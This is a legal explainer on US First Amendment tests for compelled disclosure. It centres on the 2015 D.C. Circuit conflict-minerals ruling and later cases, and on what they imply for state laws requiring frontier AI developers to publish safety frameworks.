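# Compelled safety disclosure by frontier AI developers after the 2015 conflict-minerals ruling

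## What tests do US courts apply when the state makes a company speak?

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty on a company to state or publish information. In the United States, food makers must list ingredients, public companies must file accounts, and lenders must state interest rates. Some states have extended such duties to AI developers. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws like these regulate what a company says. A company can therefore challenge them under the First Amendment, the part of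 the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech.

One of the leading precedents is *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held two to one that the government could not make companies describe products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The rest of the conflict-minerals reporting rule stayed in force, but the court did not decide whether it violated free speech because the companies had never raised that objection. How far the decision threatens AI disclosure laws depends on an older body of law, in which judges choose among three tests that differ greatly in strictness.

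### Why a forced statement counts as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and American courts have long read free-speech guarantees to limit laws that compel speech as well as laws that ban it. According to *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, the first state statute struck down on free-speech grounds was a disclosure law. It required employers to give dismissed workers a letter explaining why they had been dismissed, and Georgia's supreme court struck it down in 1894. The US Supreme Court adopted the principle in 1943, when it held in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The children were Jehovah's Witnesses with religious objections, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia.

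The Supreme Court has held that, for fully protected speech, it makes no difference whether the state compels a statement of fact or an expression of opinion or belief, such as a flag salute. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what average percentage of their receipts had reached charities over the previous 12 months. A study had found that the state's largest professional fundraisers kept well over half of the money they raised. The Court reasoned that making people say what they would not otherwise say changes the content of their speech, even when the required statement is factual.

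Seven years later, a unanimous Court repeated the point in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1995). Massachusetts courts had ordered the private organizers of South Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit an Irish-American gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching behind its own banner. The Supreme Court sided with the organizers. It said the right to choose one's own message covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid" and belongs to "business corporations generally". Those words went further than the case required, since the dispute concerned a parade and not a corporation's factual report, but judges still rely on them, and the D.C. Circuit quoted them in 2015. The same passage also mentions the exception on which most disclosure laws depend, which is that the state may at times require "purely factual and uncontroversial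 information" in commercial advertising.

### Strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and *Zauderer* review

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what someone must say, because such laws regulate the content of speech. The government has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Judges assess tailoring, or how closely a law's means fit its aim, partly by asking whether a less speech-restrictive alternative would work. The U.S. Supreme Court most recently restated the test in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which a Colorado counselor challenged a ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her talk therapy. Justice Gorsuch, writing for eight justices, called content-based laws "presumptively unconstitutional" and repeated an earlier remark that they rarely survive. North Carolina's fundraising rule failed strict scrutiny because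 the justices did not think the state's interest in informing donors was weighty enough, and they found the means too burdensome and too loosely fitted to the aim.

A state would have difficulty avoiding stricter review by calling its disclosure duty a regulation of business conduct. Courts treat laws that regulate conduct much more leniently. *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes a review in which a court asks only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem. Colorado made this argument in *Chiles* and lost because the counselor only talked, and the majority looked at the law's effect on her, not the state's label. A duty to write and publish a document would be at least as hard to classify as conduct.

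Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is speech tied closely enough to a commercial transaction to receive weaker protection. It comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. For speech that is neither misleading nor about something illegal, the state must show that:

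- its interest is substantial;
- the law directly advances that interest;
- the law is no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The state must prove each element of the test, and speculation is not enough. Laws can still pass. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, applied this test and upheld an Oregon statute that makes drug companies explain certain price increases.

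The most lenient test is named after Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. In the spring of 1982 he advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device by then off the market. He offered to work for a share of whatever his clients recovered, and promised that those who recovered nothing would owe him "no legal fees". The advertisement brought in well over 200 inquiries and led to 106 lawsuits. It did not mention that clients who lost could still owe litigation costs, which lawyers distinguish from fees. Ohio reprimanded Zauderer, in part for that omission.

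In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the parts of a lawyer's reprimand that concerned his advertisement's illustration and legal advice, but upheld the part about his failure to mention costs. Justice White wrote that the advertisement would suggest "a no-lose proposition" to a layman. He gave two reasons for reviewing the disclosure requirement leniently. First, the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". Second, requiring a speaker to add a fact is far less intrusive than a ban.

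Courts read this opinion to require that the compelled statement be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and that the disclosure requirement be reasonably related to an adequate state interest and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. White also demanded much less proof from the state than the other tests do. Ohio did not need a survey to show that people confuse fees with costs, because the risk was self-evident. A disclosure rule also would not fail merely because a less restrictive one was conceivable or because it addressed only part of a problem.

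In 1985, Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected that the majority "greatly overstates the distinction between disclosure and suppression". He would have required disclosure rules to meet the *Central Hudson* elements, including the need for evidence. He lost that argument, but versions of it keep returning, including the claim, important in 2015, that the lenient test applies only to advertising. Nothing suggests that the present Court wants to abolish the test. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed factual, noncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech among the established exceptions to strict scrutiny. But the Colorado law in that case restricted speech rather than compelling disclosure, so the passage gives little guidance on where the exception ends.

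### Two questions that come first

The tests differ so much in strictness that the choice of test often decides the case. Judges therefore spend much of their effort working out whether the speech is commercial and, if it is, which of the two less strict tests applies.

The clearest example of commercial speech is an advertisement that only proposes a sale. The rest of the category is hard to define, and the D.C. Circuit observed in 2015 that it is easier to say what falls outside it. Newspapers and books are not commercial speech merely because someone sells them for profit, nor is an editorial in the business pages merely because its subject is commerce. For mixed cases, judges look at whether the communication is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The state can also face a stricter test when it requires commercial speech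 within fully protected speech. In *Riley* the justices assumed that the percentage figure might be commercial speech on its own, but the fundraiser had to recite it during an appeal for a cause, which the First Amendment fully protects, so the stricter test applied to the whole.

Courts disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond direct dealings with customers. This uncertainty matters a good deal for AI laws, because a long public document about catastrophic risk is much further from a sale than a notice beside a "subscribe" button, even if the same company writes both.

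If the speech is commercial, courts must still choose between the two less strict tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*, and Sokhansanj and Arnold find that judges disagree about how to choose. Some apply *Zauderer* to any law that makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts, and keep *Central Hudson* for laws that restrict speech. Others start from *Central Hudson* and treat *Zauderer* as an exception to it. A minority would use *Zauderer*, the more lenient test, only where a disclosure corrects something misleading, as in the Ohio case.

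Sometimes a court doesn't have to choose between tests. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit found that Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny, so it would have passed the easier test as well. The D.C. Circuit found that the conflict-minerals rule failed intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

### A calorie count under each test

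Suppose a state makes restaurant chains print the number of calories beside each dish on the menu, and a chain sues.

A menu is an offer to sell, so a law requiring a restaurant chain to print calorie counts on its menus compels commercial speech. A judge who takes the broad view of *Zauderer* will apply the lenient test, and the law will pass with hardly any evidence from the state. The count is a measured fact about the product, disclosing it is reasonably related to the state's aim of informing customers, and printing one number per dish places little burden on the chain.

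A judge who reserves *Zauderer* for misleading advertising would apply intermediate scrutiny, because a menu without calorie counts deceives nobody. Public health is surely a substantial interest, but the state must show that printed counts directly advance it. If studies showed that the counts did not change what diners order, the state's lawyers would have to argue that a more modest aim, such as letting people know what they eat, is also substantial. The restaurant chain would argue that a leaflet at the counter serves the same purpose with less intrusion. The law would probably survive if the state had a decent evidentiary record.

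Under strict scrutiny it would probably fall. Even a judge who accepted public health as a compelling interest would notice that the state could post the counts on its own website, or pay for its own advertising campaign, without making the chain say anything. The number on the menu is the same in all three cases. (The wording matters as well: a law that made the chain call a dish "unhealthy" would demand a judgment, and later courts have fought over where facts end and judgments or controversies begin.)

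### What a preliminary injunction decides

A company that objects to a disclosure law usually wants to stop it before the first deadline, so it asks for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case proceeds. The judge mainly considers whether the company is likely to win, but also weighs the public interest and the harm to each side in the meantime. Because the judge rules before trial, often with little evidence, the ruling is a prediction about the case and not a final judgment.

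Even careful writers omit that these early rulings are provisional. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the Supreme Court as "striking down" a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centers in 2018. But according to Justia's summary of *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, the Court held that the notice for licensed clinics "likely" violates the First Amendment. A refusal to block a law is just as provisional. In March 2026 a federal judge denied a request by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block California's training-data law, but cautioned in the same opinion that xAI might still win as the case develops.

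When an appeals court rules on a preliminary injunction, its conclusions about the law outlast its forecast of who will win. In *Chiles*, a counselor asked for a preliminary injunction, and the lower courts denied it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had used too weak a test and sent the case back. Courts across the country must now follow the Supreme Court's reasoning about the proper test, however the counselor's suit ends. Similarly, when an appeals court decides that strict scrutiny governs a certain kind of report, trial judges below it will normally apply strict scrutiny to the next report of that kind.

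### Which court's law applies

The United States has twelve regional federal appeals courts, called circuits. A circuit's published decisions bind the federal trial courts in its territory and its own later panels, unless the full circuit or the Supreme Court overrules them. A company that wants to block a state law in federal court normally sues the responsible official in that state, so Ninth Circuit precedent governs challenges to California statutes, Second Circuit precedent governs challenges to New York statutes, and Seventh Circuit precedent governs challenges to Illinois statutes. Challenges to federal rules often end up in the D.C. Circuit, as the one against the Securities and Exchange Commission's conflict-minerals rule did. The outcome can depend on which circuit hears the case, because the circuits disagree. The D.C. Circuit noted a conflict over the reach of *Zauderer*, citing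 decisions from the Second and Seventh Circuits among others.

Only the Supreme Court can settle that conflict, and it has shown some interest in doing so. The drug industry has asked it to review the Ninth Circuit's Oregon ruling, in a petition now titled *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one issue is whether a reporting requirement receives and survives intermediate scrutiny so long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a specific product.

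Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it asks for the Solicitor General's views. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the Oregon law struck down. He praises a supporting brief in which, by his account, xAI warns that if Oregon wins, a government could extract any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. That seems overstated, since intermediate scrutiny still requires a substantial interest and a law that fits it. But xAI has a clear stake in the case, because a Supreme Court ruling on the test for reporting requirements would bind the courts that hear challenges to AI disclosure laws in every state.

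The 2015 ruling binds only later panels of the D.C. Circuit and the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. A Ninth Circuit panel reviewing a California AI statute may adopt the ruling's reasoning if it finds it persuasive, or reject it.

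## What did the 2015 conflict-minerals ruling decide?

Congress created the conflict-minerals disclosures in 2010 in response to the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. As the D.C. Circuit recounted, armed groups there funded themselves partly by extorting money from primitive mines in the east, and sometimes by running the mines. The mines produced gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten, which end up in phones, car parts, medical devices and golf clubs. In section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require companies that use these minerals to investigate where they came from and publish their findings. Congress expected the disclosures to reduce the armed groups' income.

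### What the rule required

The SEC adopted its rule in 2012 by three votes to two. A company had to work through it in order:

1. It checked whether the rule applied. The rule covered companies that file reports with the SEC and need any of the four minerals for a product they make or pay others to make. The SEC allowed no exception for tiny amounts.
2. It made a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", a preliminary check on whether the minerals came from the Congo or a neighboring country. If it found no reason to think so, or reasonably concluded that they were scrap, it filed a short form describing the inquiry and could stop.
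3. Otherwise it had to exercise due diligence, which meant tracing the minerals' source and the hands they had passed through.
4. If it still had reason to believe that the minerals might have come from the region, it filed a conflict minerals report. The report described the tracing, gave details of the minerals' origin and included a private audit.
5. In the report it listed the products it could not clear, and described them as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".
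6. It posted the report on its own website.

Under the statute, a product is "DRC conflict free" if its minerals did not "directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups" in the Congo or its neighbors. A company that knew its tin had financed a militia would therefore have described its products in the same words as a company that could not trace its tin. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the SEC let companies that could not determine whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups write "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit. The agency estimated that compliance would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at the start and $207 million to $609 million a year after that.

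The phrase the SEC prescribed was already a compromise. Congress had asked for a list of products "that are not DRC conflict free". The SEC changed this to products that have "not been found to be" DRC conflict free, which it considered more accurate and less open to a free-speech objection.

### What the manufacturers challenged

The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, sued, and a federal trial judge rejected all its claims in 2013. A D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Randolph, Sentelle and Srinivasan heard the group's appeal.

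Most of the appeal concerned administrative law, which requires agencies to stay within their statutes and give adequate reasons for their decisions. The manufacturers argued that the SEC should have exempted very small quantities of minerals and should not have covered companies that only contract out their manufacturing. They said the statute referred to minerals that "did originate" in the region, so the SEC could not require due diligence on minerals that "may have" originated there. They also objected to the phase-in period and said the agency had never determined whether the rule would achieve its purpose. The three judges unanimously rejected these arguments in April 2014. Judge Randolph answered the last one by writing that the SEC did not have to "measure the immeasurable", since Congress had already decided that disclosure would help and had ordered the agency to write a rule.

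The free-speech claim was much narrower. The manufacturers objected only to having to describe their products as not "DRC conflict free". The trial judge had understood them to object to those words on company websites, but their lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the claim also covered the report to the SEC. Randolph noted in a footnote to the 2014 opinion that they did not object on free-speech grounds to anything else in the report or to the other disclosures.

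The requirements for the origin inquiry, the due diligence and the rest of the report survived because the administrative-law arguments against them failed and nobody challenged them on constitutional grounds. It is therefore a mistake to cite the case as holding that the Constitution lets the government make companies research their supply chains and publish the results.

Some of the reasoning applies beyond the phrase. One argument for the rule was that Congress has broad power to regulate the securities industry. Randolph answered that, by this argument, Congress could make companies disclose the labor conditions in their foreign factories or their directors' political ideologies, and he called both examples "obviously repugnant to the First Amendment". A company challenging another disclosure requirement could quote that passage. But it was an illustration, and the court held that the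 statute and the rule violated the First Amendment only "to the extent" that they required the phrase.

### The meat-label case that forced a rehearing

In 2014 Randolph and Sentelle struck down the phrase under intermediate scrutiny. They did not use the more lenient *Zauderer* test because earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had confined it to laws that prevent consumer deception, and the SEC admitted that its rule had a different purpose. The rule failed because the SEC had no evidence that less intrusive means, such as letting companies describe their products in their own words or having the SEC publish its own list, would be less effective. Srinivasan did not join this part because the full court had just agreed to reconsider the limit on *Zauderer* in another case, and he wanted to wait for that decision.

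That case was the D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014). A 2013 regulation required meat labels to name the country where each production step took place, for example "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Meat packers and livestock producers argued that a labeling requirement had to pass intermediate scrutiny if it did not correct deception.

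Nine of the eleven judges voted to uphold the labels. Judge Williams, writing for the D.C. Circuit, reasoned that *Zauderer* rested on the advertiser's "minimal" interest in withholding facts, and that this interest is just as small when the government has an aim other than preventing deception. The court expressly overruled the part of the 2014 conflict-minerals decision that had said otherwise.

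The government still needed an adequate interest, and Williams didn't accept satisfying curiosity as enough. He pointed to origin-labeling laws going back to 1890, to evidence that shoppers wanted the information on food, and to its value when contaminated food makes people ill. Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that consumers' wish to know would, by itself, justify almost any disclosure requirement, since some customers might want to know a business owner's political affiliation.

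The court said little about when a disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", because the meat industry had hardly contested the point. The industry disliked the word "slaughtered", but the regulation let sellers write "harvested" instead. Williams allowed that a message might be controversial "for some reason other than dispute about simple factual accuracy", but the only such reason he suggested was that a disclosure might be one-sided or incomplete.

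The SEC and Amnesty International, which had joined the conflict-minerals case to defend the rule, asked the panel to reconsider its decision. The panel agreed to do so in November 2014.

### The majority's grounds in 2015

On August 18, 2015, Randolph and Sentelle reached the same result as before, for different reasons. Their main ground was that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and product labels at the point of sale. Randolph, again writing for the D.C. Circuit, counted thirteen references to advertising in the four pages of *Zauderer* on compelled disclosure. He also relied on two later Supreme Court cases. In *Hurley*, the parade case, the Court described *Zauderer* as a decision about commercial advertising. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom grower objected to paying for generic mushroom advertisements, and the Court distinguished *Zauderer* because the lawyer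 in that case had chosen to advertise.

A yearly report on a website is neither an advertisement nor a label, so *Zauderer* did not apply. The phrase then failed intermediate scrutiny for the reasons the panel had given in 2014, which Randolph did not repeat. He left open whether the report was commercial speech.

This ground matters most for AI laws because a frontier developer's safety framework also appears on a website, not in an advertisement or on a label. A court that followed Randolph would apply at least intermediate scrutiny to a law requiring such a framework, even if the framework were purely factual.

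Randolph thought the law unsettled enough to justify an alternative ground, that the rule would fail even under *Zauderer*. He accepted that the government had a sufficient interest in easing the humanitarian crisis in the Congo, but found it "entirely unproven" that the disclosures would ease it. The SEC had conceded that it could not quantify the benefits. In 2014 the panel had accepted the same gap in the evidence because administrative law let the agency rely on Congress's judgment. Randolph held that under the First Amendment the government itself had to prove that the disclosures would ease the crisis.

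That holding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Randolph acknowledged in a footnote that, under *American Meat Institute*, *Zauderer* does not require the government to prove that a disclosure will achieve its objective. For the burden of proof he relied chiefly on *Edenfield v. Fane*, a Supreme Court decision applying intermediate scrutiny. A distinction that Randolph did not draw might reconcile the holding with *American Meat Institute*. In that case, the full court excused the government from producing evidence where its goal was to inform consumers about a product. A label achieves that goal as soon as someone reads it, whereas a disclosure meant to reduce violence in a war depends on a much longer chain of events.

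He wrote that the lack of proof "in itself dooms" the requirement. He also concluded that the phrase "not conflict free" was not "purely factual and uncontroversial", repeating a passage from 2014: "Products and minerals do not fight conflicts." He considered the phrase a metaphor for moral responsibility. It made a company tell customers that its goods were "ethically tainted", even if the money had reached an armed group only indirectly. He reasoned that a company that abhorred the war might reject that judgment and want to express its disagreement by staying silent, but the government was compelling it "to confess blood on its hands".

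Two of the five SEC commissioners, Gallagher and Piwowar, had taken a similar view. They said in a joint statement that the rule made companies presume their own "guilt by association" unless they could prove otherwise.

Randolph was less successful in defining "uncontroversial". He reasoned that the word must add something to "purely factual", but then mostly raised difficulties. He asked whether a label saying that an engine contributes to global warming states a fact or an opinion, and what happens when scientists change their minds, as they had about cholesterol in eggs. He also asked whether a court should consider the dispute as it stood when the legislature passed the law, or later. He doubted that even the meat labels were uncontroversial, since Canada and Mexico had challenged them at the World Trade Organization and won. He seemed to find some merit in Amnesty's argument that the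 words were never meant as a legal test, but he was bound by the full court's decision, which had treated them as one. The opinion gives later judges an example of a phrase that fails the test, but no definition to apply to other phrases.

### Why the statutory definition did not save the phrase

The SEC replied that the statement was factual because the statute defined "DRC conflict free" and a product either met that definition or did not.

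The majority answered with an argument from the manufacturers. If defining a term were enough to make a label factual, a legislature could set measurable criteria for "environmentally sustainable" or "fair trade" and force companies to say their products were neither. The public would then hear the government's preferred language from companies that might vehemently disagree with it. Randolph also cited the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, beginning with "War is peace", as an example of official redefinition.

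The SEC also cited *Meese v. Keene*, a 1987 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge by a man who wanted to show foreign films that a statute termed "political propaganda". Randolph pointed out that the label on the films did not contain those words, and that the law had not required the man to say anything. The case showed that a government may use a loaded term in its own statute, which is very different from requiring someone else to use it.

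The fact that companies could add an explanation did not help the government's case either. The court had already reasoned in its 2014 opinion that people can nearly always explain words the government forces on them, so the chance to do so may reduce the injury but does not remove it.

### Judge Srinivasan's dissent

Srinivasan began by noting that the manufacturers did not object to finding out which products failed the statutory definition, or to listing those products in a public report. He presumed that they would not object to quoting the definition either. Some companies, including Canon, had been publishing roughly that language since the 2014 decision. If the government could require all of this, he did not see why using a shorthand for the definition should make the requirement unconstitutional.

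Srinivasan thought readers would have little trouble with the phrase. It was in quotation marks, which signal a term of art, and appeared in the middle of a long account of how the company had traced its minerals. The company could also add whatever it liked, including as strong a condemnation of the war as it wished. In one of the SEC's sample sentences for such additions, the company would say that it could not determine where its minerals came from and that federal securities law therefore required it to use the phrase. Srinivasan saw no confession of guilt in a statement like that.

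He read "uncontroversial" to mean that nobody could dispute the accuracy of the required facts. In his view, a disclosure on a controversial subject could still fall under *Zauderer*; otherwise the meat labels would have failed too. The same was true of a disclosure that embarrassed the company. The manufacturers had complained of a "scarlet letter", but courts allow the government to require calorie counts even though restaurants would rather not print high ones.

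Srinivasan accepted that a legislature could not turn every opinion into a fact by defining it. He agreed that a company could not be made to call its product "environmentally unsustainable", even if the statute tied those words to a measured quantity of ozone, because readers would still take them as an opinion. The judges therefore disagreed much less than the majority's Orwell quotation suggests. They differed over whether an ordinary reader would take "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" as a technical finding or as an accusation.

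The quotation marks and the surrounding text make the phrase look technical. But if the full definition gives readers the same information, the government loses little by using it instead. Srinivasan answered that a short, uniform phrase makes reports easier for investors and consumers to compare. It does, but a less loaded phrase could do so just as well.

### Should *Zauderer* stop at advertisements and labels?

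Srinivasan's strongest criticism was of the majority's main ground, which he said subjected a lighter burden to a stricter test. If the SEC had ordered companies to print the phrase prominently on every package, the majority would have applied the lenient test. Because the SEC instead required the same words in one yearly report on a website, the rule had to meet the stricter one. Yet any seller would prefer the website, where space is unlimited and the statement appears once.

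Randolph replied that any oddity came from *American Meat Institute*, which had extended *Zauderer* to labels that do not correct deception. This does not answer the criticism because, as Srinivasan pointed out, the oddity would remain even if the disclosure were meant to prevent deception. A corrective statement would get lenient review if it appeared on every label but not if it appeared in a yearly report.

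A better defense of the majority's line is that a lawyer who advertises has chosen to speak, and the state only makes him complete what he says. A company that does not want to discuss the Congo would be forced to raise the subject. *United Foods* gives this argument some support because it emphasizes voluntary advertising. But the distinction does not fit labels well, since a butcher must disclose where a cow was born even if he would rather not, and the full court had reviewed that duty leniently.

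Srinivasan also argued that the Supreme Court mentioned advertising so often in *Zauderer* only because the case was about an advertisement, and that the Court's reason for leniency, the value of information to consumers, applies to all commercial speech. The D.C. Circuit itself had treated corrective statements on a tobacco company's website as commercial speech in an earlier case, and the Tenth Circuit had applied *Zauderer* to a newsletter and a radio program. He wrote in 2015 that no other court had confined the test to advertisements and labels.

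He would have upheld the phrase under intermediate scrutiny as well. He defined the government's interest more narrowly than the majority did, as cutting the money armed groups made from minerals. A rule that leads manufacturers to avoid those minerals serves that interest fairly directly. He would also have judged the rule by what Congress and the SEC could reasonably expect when they adopted it. Because the subject was foreign affairs, he would have given them extra deference.

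### What happened to the rule afterwards

The first reports were due soon after the 2014 decision, so the SEC had to act before the litigation ended. Its staff issued guidance on how to comply, and the agency suspended the parts of the rule that the court had found unconstitutional (Piwowar, 2017, *Statement on the Commission's Conflict Minerals Rule*). Companies still had to investigate and report.

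The Supreme Court never reviewed the 2015 ruling. The case went back to the trial court, which entered final judgment on April 3, 2017. According to JD Supra's *SEC Provides Relief from Enforcement Actions*, the judgment set aside only the requirement to make the prescribed statement and returned everything else to the SEC. It also left unresolved Srinivasan's 2014 argument that Congress required only a list of products and that the SEC added the duty to use particular words. The majority thought he might be right but did not decide the question. If he is right, the ruling leaves the statute untouched, and the SEC could fix the defect by choosing different words.

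Piwowar, one of the two commissioners who had attacked the phrase in 2014, was by then the agency's acting chairman. Weil's *Conflict Minerals Update* (2017) reports that he told the staff to consider whether some other "descriptor" would satisfy the court. No new phrase has followed, and Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since April 2017.

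On April 7, 2017, the SEC's corporate finance staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short form, even if their minerals called for due diligence and a full report. This went well beyond the ruling, which had struck down a phrase. The staff stopped enforcing much of the surrounding regime as a matter of policy, without amending the rule. They also left companies unsure how to use the concession. Hunton's *SEC Throws a Change-up in Conflict Minerals Rule Compliance* criticizes the statement for giving no specific guidance on what a short-form filing should contain.

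Partly for that reason, most companies have carried on as before. According to *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), a guide for filers by the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies usually collect information from suppliers on a standard industry template, file the form by the end of May or the start of June, and attach a full conflict minerals report. The report typically covers their due diligence, the products concerned, the known smelters and the countries of origin. Companies do not have to describe any product as "DRC conflict free", "not found to be" conflict free, or "undeterminable", and they need an audit only if they choose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Sight Sciences, for example, filed its form and *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) with the SEC on May 29, 2026, and made the report available on its investor website.

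The remaining threat to the disclosure requirements is political. On June 2, 2026, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged President Trump to terminate, revise or waive the requirements. They argued that the rule drives American firms out of Central Africa to China's advantage, and cited a government audit that found the rule had not reduced violence in the Congo. Their letter relies on powers the statute gives the President, and it does not mention the First Amendment. The President does not appear to have acted on the letter.

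## What have courts since treated as controversy or opinion?

The D.C. Circuit struck down the conflict-minerals phrase without defining "purely factual and uncontroversial", the standard a required statement must meet to qualify for lenient *Zauderer* review. Other judges have had to apply that standard to cancer warnings, notices in pregnancy clinics, disclosures about phone radiation and reports on hate speech. A statement can lose lenient review because it expresses an opinion or because it is controversial. Courts then apply a stricter test to the law, and most of the laws that reached that test in these cases failed it.

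### Labels built on the state's own definition

The 2015 majority took part of its reasoning from an older case about video games. In 2005 Illinois ordered retailers to put a four-square-inch sticker with the number "18" on every "sexually explicit" game. Retailers also had to display three large signs about the industry's age ratings and give customers brochures explaining them. The law defined a game as sexually explicit if the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that it pandered to sexual interest and depicted sex or nudity in a way patently offensive for minors.

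Illinois argued that the sticker it required on sexually explicit video games was a factual disclosure, like a label telling buyers that a product contains mercury. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Entertainment Software Association v. Rod R. Blagojevich* (2006). It reasoned that whether a product contains a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but whether a game is sexually explicit depends on who defines the term. Even a precise definition would be "the State's definition", and a retailer might have a different one. In the court's view, the sticker conveyed a "subjective and highly controversial message".

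The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the sticker requirement failed. Illinois could have told parents about the existing ratings through a public campaign, and it had not explained why a smaller sticker would not be enough. The sign and brochure requirements also failed, because they made shops endorse a private ratings board's standards even if they disagreed with them.

The D.C. Circuit cited *Blagojevich* in 2015 for the point that a statutory definition of "conflict free" could not make the label factual. But applying the Illinois definition meant judging what was offensive, while applying the conflict-minerals definition meant finding out whether money had reached an armed group, which is a question of fact even when nobody can answer it. *Blagojevich* clearly supports the view that a legislature cannot turn a judgment into a fact by defining it. It gives weaker support to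 the D.C. Circuit's further step of rejecting a factual definition because the label attached to it sounded like an accusation. The best evidence for that step is the Seventh Circuit's remark that even a precise definition would not have helped Illinois.

### When the topic is the controversy

In 2018 the Supreme Court gave "uncontroversial" much more force. *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which offer pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that California had public programs offering "immediate free or low-cost access" to family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a county telephone number. Clinics could post the notice in the waiting room, hand it out or show it at check-in. In some counties it had to appear in 13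 languages.

In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court held five to four that California's notice requirement for clinics likely violated the First Amendment, although nobody disputed that the notice was accurate. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, gave two reasons for refusing to apply *Zauderer*. The notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and its subject was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny because it did not apply to many other clinics that served the same women and because California could have advertised its programs itself.

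Unlicensed centers had to post a different notice, stating that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities and that they had no licensed medical provider. These were plain facts about the centers themselves. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* covered the notice, because the notice would have failed even under that test. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the burden was heavy because the notice had to be in 48-point type at the entrance and stand out in every advertisement. This half of the case therefore concerns justification and burden, and is not a ruling on controversy.

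Thomas did not say whether the topic alone would have ruled out *Zauderer* for the licensed notice. If so, a true statement about a company's own product could lose lenient review whenever the public is divided over the subject. The majority tried to prevent that reading by saying it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, was not reassured and predicted litigation over much ordinary regulation.

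### Warnings about disputed science

The Ninth Circuit soon had to decide how broadly *NIFLA* applied. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency radiation. Tushnet (2017) recounts in *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* that the first version included a sentence saying the potential risk was greater for children. A trial judge held that federal law overrode that sentence, and the city removed it. The remaining text explained that the federal government sets exposure guidelines for phones, warned that people who carry a switched-on, connected phone in a pocket or bra may exceed those guidelines, and referred customers to the manual.

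The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*, and in *CTIA* (2019) two of the three judges again refused to block the phone notice. Courthouse News quotes Judge Fletcher as saying that a factual statement does not become controversial merely because someone can tie it "in some way to a controversial issue". He read *NIFLA* as a case about forcing a speaker to take sides in a heated political controversy, which the phone notice did not do. Free Speech For People (2019), a campaign group that had supported the SEC in the conflict-minerals case, notes that the court also read *NIFLA* to require that a disclosure relate to the seller's own product or service. The phone notice met that requirement too.

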